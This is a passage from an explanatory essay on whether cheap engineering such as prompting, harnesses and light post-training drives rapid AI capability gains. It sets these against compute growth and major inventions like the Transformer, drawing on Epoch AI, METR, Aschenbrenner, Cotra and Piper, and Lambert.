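# Whether incremental engineering improvements drive rapid gains in AI capability

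## What counts as an incremental improvement and how its gain is measured

Incremental improvements are changes that make an AI system better, cost little compared with training a new frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day), and need no new scientific idea. For example, a developer can rewrite the instructions the system receives, connect it to a search engine, fix the software that runs it, or train it a little further on a few thousand good examples. These changes are worth studying partly because the sources of progress have shifted. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from work done after the main training run and from extra computation at the time of use. Earlier gains came largely from bigger models, more data and more computing power.

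### Models, training and inference

A language model is a program that continues text. In an example from *How coding agents work*, by the programmer Simon Willison, a model given the phrase "the cat sat on the" will almost certainly supply "mat". The text given to the model is called the prompt. The model processes text as tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of one. It keeps no memory from one prompt to the next, so the software around it has to resend the entire conversation each time the user adds a line.

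Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, they feed it billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, whenever its output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pretraining runs that use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves and reasons. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer.

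Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Inference compute is the number used each time someone runs the finished model. Reasoning models use a lot of inference compute because they write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer.

Post-training often takes little compute, but it can take a lot. According to *AI software progress*, a collection of articles from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. A reinforcement learning campaign on that scale is not an incremental improvement, though a fine-tuning run on 1,000 examples is. Reasoning training is harder to classify. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that the first reasoning models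 probably took less than 20% more compute to train than the models they grew out of. But the same article treats the method as a major algorithmic innovation, so its introduction does not count as incremental under the definition above, while the many small refinements since then may.

### What a harness adds

A model on its own can only produce output; it cannot open a file, run a program or check whether its code works. The software that supplies these abilities is called the harness, or sometimes the "scaffold" or "wrapper". *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent built on a language model as a model plus a harness, and gives the harness six jobs: presenting observations to the model, managing what goes into the prompt, controlling the sequence of steps, carrying out actions, storing the state of the work, and checking results. *Harness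 Engineering for Self-Improvement*, by the AI researcher Lilian Weng (2026), compares the harness to an operating system, which hides complexity behind a simple interface.

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) shows how the parts fit together by following a small coding task through Codex CLI, the coding agent he works on at OpenAI. The user asks it to add an architecture diagram to README.md, the file that introduces a software project.

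The harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of which folders the agent may change, the name of the current folder and, at the end, the user's request. One of the tools is a shell, which runs typed commands. The model's first output is a request to run `cat README.md`, which prints the contents of the file. The harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and sends the full prompt back to the model. It handles further requests, such as one to write the diagram into the file, the same way. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary message saying that the diagram is in place. In Bolin's example, the user then complains that the diagram is missing the bike shed, and the loop starts again with everything so far included in the prompt.

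Willison thinks a basic version of this takes a few dozen lines of code, but a good one takes much more work because of the details. Each pass through the loop lengthens the prompt, and a model can accept only a limited number of tokens at once, so Codex replaces the history with a compact substitute when it passes a set length. The system can also reuse earlier computation, but only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one. Bolin reports that Codex at one point listed some tools in an inconsistent order, which prevented this reuse. Keeping the list in a fixed order is a very small engineering change, but it reduces the computation a long session needs.

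### The kinds of incremental improvement

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews many such changes and sorts them by what the developer alters. The simplest is the prompt. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues put a few worked solutions into the prompt, and the model then wrote out its own steps on new problems and did better at arithmetic and logic. This technique is called chain-of-thought prompting, and developers later trained reasoning models to write out their steps.

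Giving a model tools is another kind of incremental improvement. Toolformer is a fairly small model fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translation system and a question-answering system. Harness code can also organise many calls to a model into a search. In Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), the model proposes several next steps for a programming problem, the harness tests the resulting code, and the model comments on what failed. The search then continues along the branches with the best estimated value.

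A developer can also generate many answers and keep one. Karl Cobbe and colleagues used a model to generate solutions to 7,500 mathematical word problems, then fine-tuned it on those solutions to predict whether a solution was correct. For each new problem, the original model generated 100 solutions and this "verifier" selected the one to submit. InstructGPT is the standard example of light further training. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 human demonstrations of following instructions, then applied reinforcement learning with a second model that predicted which answers people would prefer.

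The user interface belongs on the list of incremental improvements, though Davidson and colleagues have no category for it. The first language models required the user to write a passage that the answer would naturally complete. Developers then moved to a chat format, which is much easier to use for a person with a question. As Willison points out, chat is still text completion, because the software lays the prompt out as a dialogue and the model fills in the next reply.

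The costs of these examples differ more than the word "cheap" suggests. Davidson and colleagues estimated them as follows.

| Example | One-time training, as a share of pretraining compute | Inference compute per answer, against the plain model |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | none | up to 10 times |
| Toolformer | about 0.1% | about the same |
| LATS, on programming problems | none | about 80 times |
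| Verifier with 100 candidate answers | about 0.05% | about 200 times |
| InstructGPT | about 0.3% | about the same |

All of them are cheap to develop, but some are expensive to run. The estimates also leave out labour. One later verifier depended on 800,000 human judgements of individual reasoning steps, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

The kinds of improvement become harder to separate over time. Guo and colleagues describe how developers now train planning, tool use and error recovery into the model itself, so newer models no longer need a harness to supply them. This process, called absorption, makes it hard to credit a gain permanently to either the model or the harness. Absorption may also have limits. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports experiments in which models trained to work without a harness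 performed worse than models of the same size that had one, although larger models could narrow or close the gap.

### Three things called "gain"

The most common way to report an improvement is as a higher score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. Although scores are easy to publish, they are hard to compare. A five-point gain on a hard mathematics test may represent more progress than the same gain on a general-knowledge quiz, and scores also depend on how many attempts the rules allow.

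Compute-equivalent gain is an attempt to measure different improvements in a common unit. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve performance as much as the change does. Davidson and colleagues measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, first without the change and then with it. They then estimate the compute C′ that a model without the change would need to reach the second level of performance. The gain is C′ divided by C.

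If a model's test score rises by 8 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and a better prompt adds 4 points, the prompt improves the score as much as multiplying training compute by 10^(4/8), or about 3.2. Davidson and colleagues used the same reasoning to measure the gain from an improved way to train a verifier. Increasing pretraining compute about 200-fold had raised the score by 20 points, and the new method raised it by 8, so the method was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 200^(8/20), or roughly 8. Most of the changes they surveyed were equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 5.

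Epoch AI applied the measure to reasoning training by fitting a more flexible, S-shaped curve to the scores of ordinary GPT models. From that curve, it estimated that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions.

The calculated gain depends heavily on the slope. If a tenfold increase in compute brought 4 points in the first example instead of 8, the same prompt would have a gain of 10. If it brought 1 point, the gain would be 10,000, although the prompt's effect on the score would be unchanged. A huge gain may therefore mean only that extra training compute does little for that particular test. If extra compute doesn't raise the score at all, the gain can't be calculated. This is true of many harnesses, since no bare model of any size can browse the web or run a program, and Davidson and colleagues declined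 to give estimates for several of them. They also obtained a gain of 0.05 for chain-of-thought prompting on one dataset, which taken literally would make the technique very harmful. They dismissed the number as meaningless because the larger of the two comparison models had scored worse than the smaller one. Epoch AI notes that the training run implied by a very large gain may be impossible, because not enough data exists for it.

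Even a sound estimate applies only to the tasks and models used to produce it. On tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, Toolformer beat a model trained with 20 times as much compute, but it showed no significant improvement in translation, even though it had access to a translator. Chain-of-thought prompting had a gain of about 9 on two mathematics benchmarks when Davidson and colleagues used Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little data for its size. The gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven datasets, most of them less mathematical, with a later family of models that was probably better trained. Estimates for one technique can vary this much, so any single estimate should be treated as rough.

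The measured gain can also depend on scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) defines the gain as the factor by which an innovation reduces the compute needed for a given result, so halving the compute is a gain of 2. This agrees with the definition by extra compute if the improvement saves the same factor at every level of performance. If the improvement instead makes performance rise faster with compute, the two definitions give different answers, and the gain grows with the size of the model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites a comparison in which the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older model design, rose from 6.3 times to 26 times as training compute increased thirtyfold. The measured gain then depends heavily on the choice of baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) shows that progress can look unbounded when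 measured against one design and absent when measured against another.

The measure also leaves out inference compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times more tokens with extended thinking on, and Epoch AI attributes about half of its gain over the previous version to that longer thinking. Some of the compute apparently saved in training is therefore used later, when the model runs. Gains from several changes are also unlikely to multiply. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns when developers combine them on the same task, but had too little data to test this.

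A third meaning of gain is usefulness to a person, which the other two capture poorly. Human judges preferred InstructGPT's answers so strongly that the implied compute-equivalent gain exceeded 3,900, yet the model showed no gain on many standard language benchmarks. The preference figure overstates the improvement, though, because OpenAI had trained the model to win exactly that kind of comparison. Benchmarks can also overstate usefulness, since they tend to consist of self-contained tasks with checkable answers, and Epoch AI warns that developers can tune models to them in ways that do not carry over to ordinary work. Finding out whether a change helps people requires observing them as they use it, which is slower and more expensive than running a benchmark.

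Three questions about incremental improvements are in dispute. The first is how large their gains are, both compared with those from larger training runs and rare inventions such as the Transformer, and on work that matters outside a benchmark. The second is which companies and researchers have reason to make these improvements, and whether the profitable improvements also make systems more capable. The third is what a supply of cheap improvements implies for the pace of progress. Davidson and colleagues expected researchers to keep finding such improvements, but left open whether there is a limit to how much these can add to a given model.

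## The view that cheap engineering produces large gains

The case for cheap engineering is based on the idea that a language model can do more than it shows when someone simply types in a question. If so, a developer who finds and removes whatever is holding it back can use abilities the model already gained in an expensive training run. Ajeya Cotra, who researches the future of AI, and the journalist Kelsey Piper made this case in *Scale, schlep, and systems* (2023), a post on their blog Planned Obsolescence. A year later Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, made a more ambitious version part of his forecast of human-level AI.

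### Scale and schlep

Cotra and Piper use "schlep" to mean the unglamorous work of turning a model into a usable system. This includes most of the incremental improvements described above and a lot of ordinary software engineering. They use "scale" to mean training larger models on more data with more compute. Scale also includes small changes to training methods that use compute more efficiently, so Cotra and Piper count some inexpensive ideas as scale.

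Cotra and Piper begin their argument with how a model answers by default. It starts immediately, produces one word at a time, and cannot stop to think or go back to revise. They compare this to taking an exam as if in a live television interview. A person in that position would do worse than their knowledge allows, and so might a model. A model may also fail to use its abilities because it is doing the wrong task. If it was trained only to continue text, it may respond to a question with the sort of text that surrounds such questions on a website, even if it could have answered.

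The next premise is that simple steps bring out these abilities. Asking a model to show its work improves its answers to many kinds of problems, and a little training on human ratings gets it to answer questions, both without making the model larger.

Cotra and Piper also thought that this work had barely begun. Their main example of an agent was Auto-GPT, a program that repeatedly prompted a model to pursue a goal. It was unreliable, and users complained that it kept doing more research instead of starting the task. They expected better prompting and fine-tuning to help a good deal. They also imagined more elaborate aids, such as a text editor in which the model could revise its work, or a separate channel for its notes. This premise had the least evidence behind it in 2023, because Auto-GPT's flaws showed that there was room for improvement, but not that cheap engineering would produce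 it.

Finally, they argued that schlep helps stronger models more, much as a scratchpad helps a brilliant mathematician more than it helps a six-year-old. The argument depends heavily on this point. If a harness adds 5 points to any model's score, the gains from a stronger model and a better harness simply add up. But if the harness adds 5 points to a weak model and 15 to a strong one, each new model also makes existing engineering more valuable. Cotra and Piper concluded that scale and schlep would both improve quickly and could reinforce each other.

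They wrote that scale had been "by far the biggest factor" in the improvement of language models up to that point. But they claimed that schlep could make systems built on GPT-4-level models much more useful within five years even if nobody trained a larger model, just as ChatGPT had won a huge audience with nearly the same technology as InstructGPT.

### Chain-of-thought prompting as the model case

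Cotra and Piper explain chain-of-thought prompting at more length than any other example, and Aschenbrenner also opens his argument with it. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight solved problems into the prompt before the real question. In one of them, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary prompt would give only the answer, 11. Theirs also spelled out that 2 cans of 3 balls make 6, and that 5 + 6 = 11. They then asked the model how many apples a cafeteria had if it started with 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model replied 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

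On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the change raised the score of Google's largest PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9%. This was slightly better than the 55% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3 with the verifier described earlier, though PaLM was about three times the size of GPT-3. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) then showed that even the examples were unnecessary. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, then sent the question and its output back with a second prompt asking for the final answer. An InstructGPT model's score on GSM8K rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. The same words did not improve scores on common-sense questions, which need less working out.

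It is easy to see why this result impressed people. Five words, with no training at all, had almost quadrupled a score, and Kojima and colleagues took it as a hint of "untapped" abilities in large models. But there is more than one explanation of what the words do, and Wei and colleagues tested several by changing the worked examples:

- The model wrote a row of dots before answering, as many as there were characters in the equation it needed. This gave it extra computation without any reasoning, and it did about as well as with the ordinary prompt.
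- The model wrote its reasoning after the answer. If the examples had merely helped it recall relevant knowledge, this should have worked too, but again the score hardly moved.
- The model wrote only an equation before the answer. This helped with problems of one or two steps, but not much on GSM8K, where turning the story into an equation is the difficult part.

So the written steps themselves seem to matter, and theoretical work suggests why. A Transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that writing T intermediate tokens raises that limit to about T, because the model can read each result back and continue from it, which it can't do with a row of dots. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds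 that a chain that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length adds little power, while one that grows in proportion to the length adds much more. These results describe what a Transformer could compute in principle, and a trained model may fall well short of them.

This complicates the claim that the model already had the ability. The skill it uses to write sensible steps must be in its weights, since prompting does not change them. But the prompt also lets the model work through the problem at greater length, which uses extra inference compute each time.

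Chain-of-thought prompting also gave the best early evidence that stronger models gain more. Wei and colleagues saw improvements only in models with around 100 billion weights. Most models with fewer than 10 billion did worse with the technique because they wrote fluent but illogical steps. The necessary size has since fallen, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes partly to fine-tuning for chain of thought. The paper also notes that developers can transfer a large model's reasoning methods to one with orders of magnitude fewer weights.

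As developers trained models to reason in writing, the prompt helped much less. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on GSM8K. Mathstral, which its developer had tuned for mathematics, scored 83.8% when it saw only the problem. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised this to 86.1%, but with worked examples from the dataset the model scored at most 74.2%. The researchers suspect that the examples distracted the model by making it copy an unfamiliar style. The prompt still raised the score of Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model, from 67.3% to 81.4%.

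Written reasoning can still matter when prompting for it adds little. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, note that most experiments compare chain-of-thought prompting with a request for a direct answer, but many models ignore that request and write out their working anyway. Nothing prevented this in 16 of the 20 published comparisons they found. They tested Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's flagship model, on 398 competition mathematics questions with its reasoning mode switched off. Chain-of-thought prompting scored only 2.7 points higher than a request for the answer alone. They then wrote the opening of the answer for the model and cut it off after 16 more tokens, so that it had no room to reason. The gain over these forced answers was 16.0 points.

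The same experiment bears on Cotra and Piper's last premise. Across 29 smaller models on competition mathematics, each extra point of accuracy in a model's forced answers was associated with 1.07 more points of gain from chain of thought. With requested answers, the figure was only 0.03. Stronger models therefore benefited more from reasoning in writing, but many of them already did it unasked, so telling them to do so added little. The pattern was less clear when Ariel and colleagues compared models of different sizes within eight series, each from one developer. With forced answers, larger models gained more in all eight series on a test of logic and language, but in only four on competition mathematics.

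### Unhobbling and the step from chatbot to agent

Aschenbrenner credited cheap improvements with more of recent progress than Cotra and Piper had. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), he divides progress into three sources and measures the first two in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Training compute had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms added about as much. The third source is "unhobbling", or fixing obvious faults that keep a model from using what it has learned. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) describes the scheme as multiplicative, so progress from one source increases the value of progress from the others.

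Aschenbrenner's examples go well beyond prompts. He notes that human raters preferred a small InstructGPT model to an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. On SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, GPT-4 solved about 2% by itself and 14% to 23% inside Devin, an early coding agent. OpenAI's continued post-training of GPT-4 raised its score on a set of competition mathematics problems from about 50% to 72%. He also includes the increase in maximum prompt length from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to over a million in Gemini 1.5 Pro. Not all of this counts as incremental improvement, since a model that can read a million tokens may need substantial changes to its design and training. Aschenbrenner admits that unhobbling is hard to put on the same scale as compute, but he judges its gains to be roughly as large as those from larger training runs. He thinks that algorithmic progress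 and unhobbling together may account for most of the current trend.

He thought the models of 2024 were still badly hobbled because they had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer, and mostly answered without thinking first. He proposed three steps to turn such a chatbot into something like a remote colleague: give it the background a new employee picks up in the first month, teach it to work on a problem for much longer, and let it use a computer as a person does.

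Most of the argument depends on the step about working for longer. Aschenbrenner treated each token as a word of inner speech and assumed that people think at about 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, a few hundred tokens, about as many as GPT-4 could use coherently, correspond to a few minutes of thought, and several million correspond to months of work. To estimate the possible gain from longer thinking, he used a result from the board game Hex, in which about 16 times more compute during play had the same effect as 10 times more in training. If language models behaved similarly, 10,000 times more thinking would equal roughly 1,000 times more training compute. Nobody had shown that they would, and he presented the figure as a possibility. He also warned that unhobbling might not go so far and that progress could stop at expert chatbots.

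Critics thought the step from chatbot to agent was harder than he implied. A longer prompt helps little if the model loses track of its own work, and saying that a model needs to stay on course for a million tokens mostly restates the problem. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that giving a model tools does not teach it when to use them or which results to trust. Similarly, chain of thought helps only if the model picks the right intermediate questions and answers each correctly. Kannegieter was especially worried about fabricated statements, because an AI researcher that invents a small share of its findings and then builds on them will soon produce nothing of value. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right and never notices a mistake will finish a 100-step task correctly only about 37% of the time.

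Events have mostly supported Aschenbrenner's view. Models have since solved nearly all of a harder version of the abstract puzzles that Kannegieter cited as evidence that they could not reason. On the puzzles he cited, the best system had scored 43% and people averaged 84%. Flagship models from three leading developers now reason by default, and Ariel and colleagues found that users can no longer turn this off. Agents run commands, edit files and correct their own errors, and the best often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The remote worker that Aschenbrenner expected by 2027 would do more, completing weeks of work alone.

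The critics were more accurate about how much work the step would take. Aschenbrenner suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach a model to plan and correct itself, though he accepted in a footnote that this would require a new kind of training. The first reasoning models needed little extra compute, but Epoch AI classes the method behind them as a major innovation, and developers later spent much more to scale it up. The progress from chatbots to agents is therefore strong evidence that the models of 2024 had a lot of unused potential, but weaker evidence that cheap engineering was enough to release it.

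### Two early measurements

Striking examples can mislead because people tend to forget the tricks that failed. The 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues covered a wider range of techniques, in five categories: tools, prompts, scaffolding, choosing among candidate solutions, and fine-tuning data.

They estimated most of the compute-equivalent gains from published results and ran no experiments of their own. They looked for cases in which a smaller model with an improvement beat a larger model without it, then divided the larger model's training compute by the smaller model's. For example, a version of AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, with 300 million weights did better when it generated a million candidate programs than a version with 9 billion weights that generated a thousand. The larger version had taken about 100 times more compute to train, so generating more candidates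 was worth a factor of at least 100. The smaller version, however, had to generate 1,000 times as many programs for each problem.

The published summary gives the typical gain as 5 to 20 times in its opening lines and 5 to 30 times in its list of results. The one-time cost was always below 10% of the cost of pretraining and often below 0.1%. Most of the improvements left inference costs unchanged, but a few raised them by a factor of about 100 or more.

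These figures describe techniques that worked, on the tests where they worked best. Davidson and colleagues usually kept the highest estimate they could find for each benchmark, and they warn that researchers tend to report comparisons that favor their own methods. Some of the gains were also unavailable to the best models. A small model called Orca gained about a factor of 10 from training on explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but this method requires a better model to write the explanations. The survey suggested that generating many answers and submitting the most common one was a one-time gain, whereas tool use, training data and agent design could be improved further.

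In March 2024, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a more controlled test of how much more capable a model might become if somebody made a modest effort to improve it after a safety evaluation. It assembled 195 tasks, including programming puzzles, repairs to faulty servers, difficult science questions and a small machine-learning experiment. It used none of them to develop its agents, and allowed each attempt up to 500,000 tokens, far more than an efficient solution would need.

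The researchers first held the harness fixed and changed the post-training. A basic agent, with little more than a short prompt and the ability to run code, completed 5% of the tasks with the raw GPT-4 model and 30% with the version OpenAI released in June 2023. They then kept that version and improved the harness. They added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and had the agent generate eight possible actions at every step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. These changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

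OpenAI's post-training improved performance about as much as switching METR's best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did. This supports the idea that a raw model has a lot of unused ability. But OpenAI had already unlocked most of the ability the experiment found, and a determined outside team added little. Two popular open-source agents did worse than the basic agent with the same model, so extra software can easily lower performance. Aschenbrenner cites these results as a rise from 5% to nearly 40% through better post-training, tools and scaffolding. The figures are correct, but only the last 8 percentage points came from METR's tools and scaffolding, and that gain may have been due to chance.

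The experiment could overstate or understate the effect of post-training. The researchers spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so its 5% is probably too low and the measured effect too high. But they could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service, and they left out some obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. METR itself expected that substantial room for improvement remained.

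### Post-training as elicitation

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who develops open models, offers an explanation for results like these. In his Interconnects newsletter article *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he argues that post-training mainly draws out and strengthens useful behaviour a model already picked up in pretraining. He compares post-training to the work Formula 1 teams do during a season. Most teams begin the year with a new chassis and engine and then work on aerodynamics and other systems, and the best teams gain more speed during the season than from one chassis to the next.

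Lambert's own group raised the average score of its OLMoE model on its set of post-training evaluations from 35 to 48 "without touching the majority of pretraining". But Lambert counts high-quality data added near the end of pretraining as post-training, and an average does not show which abilities improved. He also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said that most of the improvements in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 came from post-training.

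The main alternative is that post-training teaches new skills. Its supporters can point to OpenMathInstruct 2, where mathematical performance kept improving with up to 14.3 million training examples. Lambert replies that most of that improvement came from the early examples, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now produces much better results. He reasons that a model could hardly learn mathematics from so few problems, so it must be learning to use what it already knows. But using few problems doesn't necessarily make training cheap, because a model may attempt each one many times during reinforcement learning. Lambert accepts that post-training can teach new skills, and that it is hard to tell whether a skill is truly new or was already in the pretraining data.

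He also rejects a stronger version of his own position, the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost everything in pretraining and that a small set of further examples only teaches it a style. A few thousand examples can transform how a model writes and raise its scores on narrow tests, but those gains do not always carry over to harder tasks. Reinforcement learning on mathematics can also improve reasoning on other subjects, which is more than a change of style.

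Lambert thinks most of the improvements users notice come from post-training, but he calls pretraining "arguably the most important part of the training stack". Larger base models can absorb a wider range of changes, so scaling up also makes post-training faster and more productive. He thinks this is why the biggest companies keep building enormous computing clusters.

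## The view that compute and a few major inventions do most of the work

Lambert's respect for pretraining hints at a rival account of AI progress, in which growth in training compute has produced most of the gains and a few inventions, above all the Transformer, have produced most of the rest. On this view, the many small refinements developers make each year add much less than one would expect from their number.

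In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Even if that estimate is right, the compute that developers used for training grew far more, by a factor of about 10 million over roughly the same period. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT trace most of the algorithmic gain to two changes whose benefits increase with the size of the training run. If they are right, much of the gain credited to better algorithms also depended on more compute.

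### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Researchers can't repeat the field's history at full scale with different algorithms, so they mostly work from records of existing models. They need each model's release date, a measure of its performance and an estimate of its training compute, which companies often keep secret.

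The simplest way to measure gains in training efficiency is to pick a level of performance and see how quickly the training compute used to reach it fell from one model to the next. Few models reach exactly the same level, so one odd pair can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Ho's 2026 review for Epoch AI points out that a fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of more than 200 million times (5^12) in a year.

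The figure of 22,000 comes instead from a statistical model. Ho and colleagues fitted an equation to data on hundreds of language models. It related how well each model predicted text to the model's size, training data and date. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.83 a year. At that rate, the gain reaches 22,000 in a little under ten years.

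Ho has since described a serious weakness in this method. In the equation, the quality of algorithms and data depended only on the date, although some developers have better methods than others in the same year. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower as a result. The equation also gives only a total and does not show which inventions produced it.

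### Taking the gain apart

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct the total from its parts. They began with ablations, experiments in which researchers remove or replace one component of a system to measure its contribution. They took a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million weights, swapped in an older component, and retrained the model. They then measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

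Most of the components made little difference. A newer formula for the network's individual units saved a factor of 1.17, and a better way of encoding word order saved a factor of 1.44. Rescaling the network's internal values before rather than after each main computation saved a factor of 1.87. A modern optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, saved a factor of 1.67. Results differed by less than 5% between schedules for changing the size of those adjustments.

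Multiplying such numbers together exaggerates the total. When the researchers put back four older components at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, whereas multiplying the separate results implied 3.55 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in a Model T. Parts designed to work together lose more when only one of them is replaced. Moving from an LSTM to a modern Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at this small scale, compared with the 21.7 that multiplication would give.

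Some improvements are hard to test on tiny models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates for them from other research. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, contributed at most a factor of 2. Better datasets contributed at most a factor of about 3, and better ways of dividing text into tokens about 1.6. Together these multiply to a little under 10, bringing the full total to about 76, which is almost 300 times too small to explain the 22,000-fold gain.

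### How one invention can look like yearly progress

The researchers then asked whether the missing gain appears only in larger models. They trained a series of LSTMs and Transformers, from about 1.6 million weights to between 20 and 30 million, and plotted loss against compute. An LSTM reads text in order and carries forward a running summary, while a Transformer can look back directly at earlier tokens. For both designs, loss followed a curve of the form

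loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α sets how quickly the rest shrinks as compute grows. It was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers. For a Transformer with the four older components it was 0.089, so those later refinements hardly changed the slope at all.

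When loss falls faster with compute under a new method than under an old one, the new method's measured gain grows with compute. Suppose, for simplicity, that the removable loss is C^(−0.10) with the old method and C^(−0.15) with the new one. To match a new-method model trained with compute C, the old method needs C^1.5, so the new method's gain is a factor of C^0.5. Now suppose developers adopt the new method in year 0, change nothing else afterwards, and use four times as much compute each year, which is close to the historical rate.

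| Year | Compute used | Compute the old method would need | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 | 400 | 8,000 | 20 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 64,000 | 40 |
| 3 | 6,400 | 512,000 | 80 |

The gain doubles every year. A researcher with only this record would conclude that algorithms were improving steadily and rapidly, though nobody had improved them since year 0. A developer limited to 100 units would stay at a gain of 10. The innovation is scale-dependent, meaning its value grows with the size of the training run, so a single invention can produce an exponential trend.

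The real measurements show the same pattern. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach the best level compared. (The figures of 6.3 and 26 given earlier come from a previous version of the experiments.) Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 2023 training budgets and estimate that, at that scale, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

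The other scale-dependent change was a correction to a rule for allocating compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models. Under their rule, a developer with a hundred times more compute would train a model about 29 times larger on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, so each should rise about tenfold. The old rule did little harm in small runs but wasted more compute as runs grew. Correcting it had improved compute efficiency by a factor of about 3.7 by 2023.

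The remaining improvements contributed a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Since the gains multiply, the researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. MIT FutureTech, where several of them work, gave 91% in its summary of the earlier version, which extended the curves to the larger compute budgets of 2025.

The efficiency of the latest Transformer designs appears to rise by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it stays constant at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. For very small models, a decade of algorithmic progress may have raised efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the gain from faster chips.

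These totals rely heavily on extrapolation. The 2023 compute budgets are about 100,000 times larger than those of the largest LSTM runs in the experiments. When the researchers changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at one point. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, so that finding is more reliable than the total. LSTMs may also look worse than they should, because nobody has spent years learning how to train large ones well.

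The Chinchilla correction is hard to classify as either a great invention or a small tweak. It changed the ratio of training data to model size, which required no new design, and labs could adopt it in their next training run at no extra cost. But finding the error took many large training runs. An improvement can therefore be simple and easy to copy but require a lot of compute to discover.

### Better data as a rival explanation

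Ho accepts that scale dependence explains part of the trend, but not all of it. DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency had improved tenfold each year, the rate Ho thinks may hold now, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet their designs are not that different. He thinks much of the efficiency gain comes from better training data.

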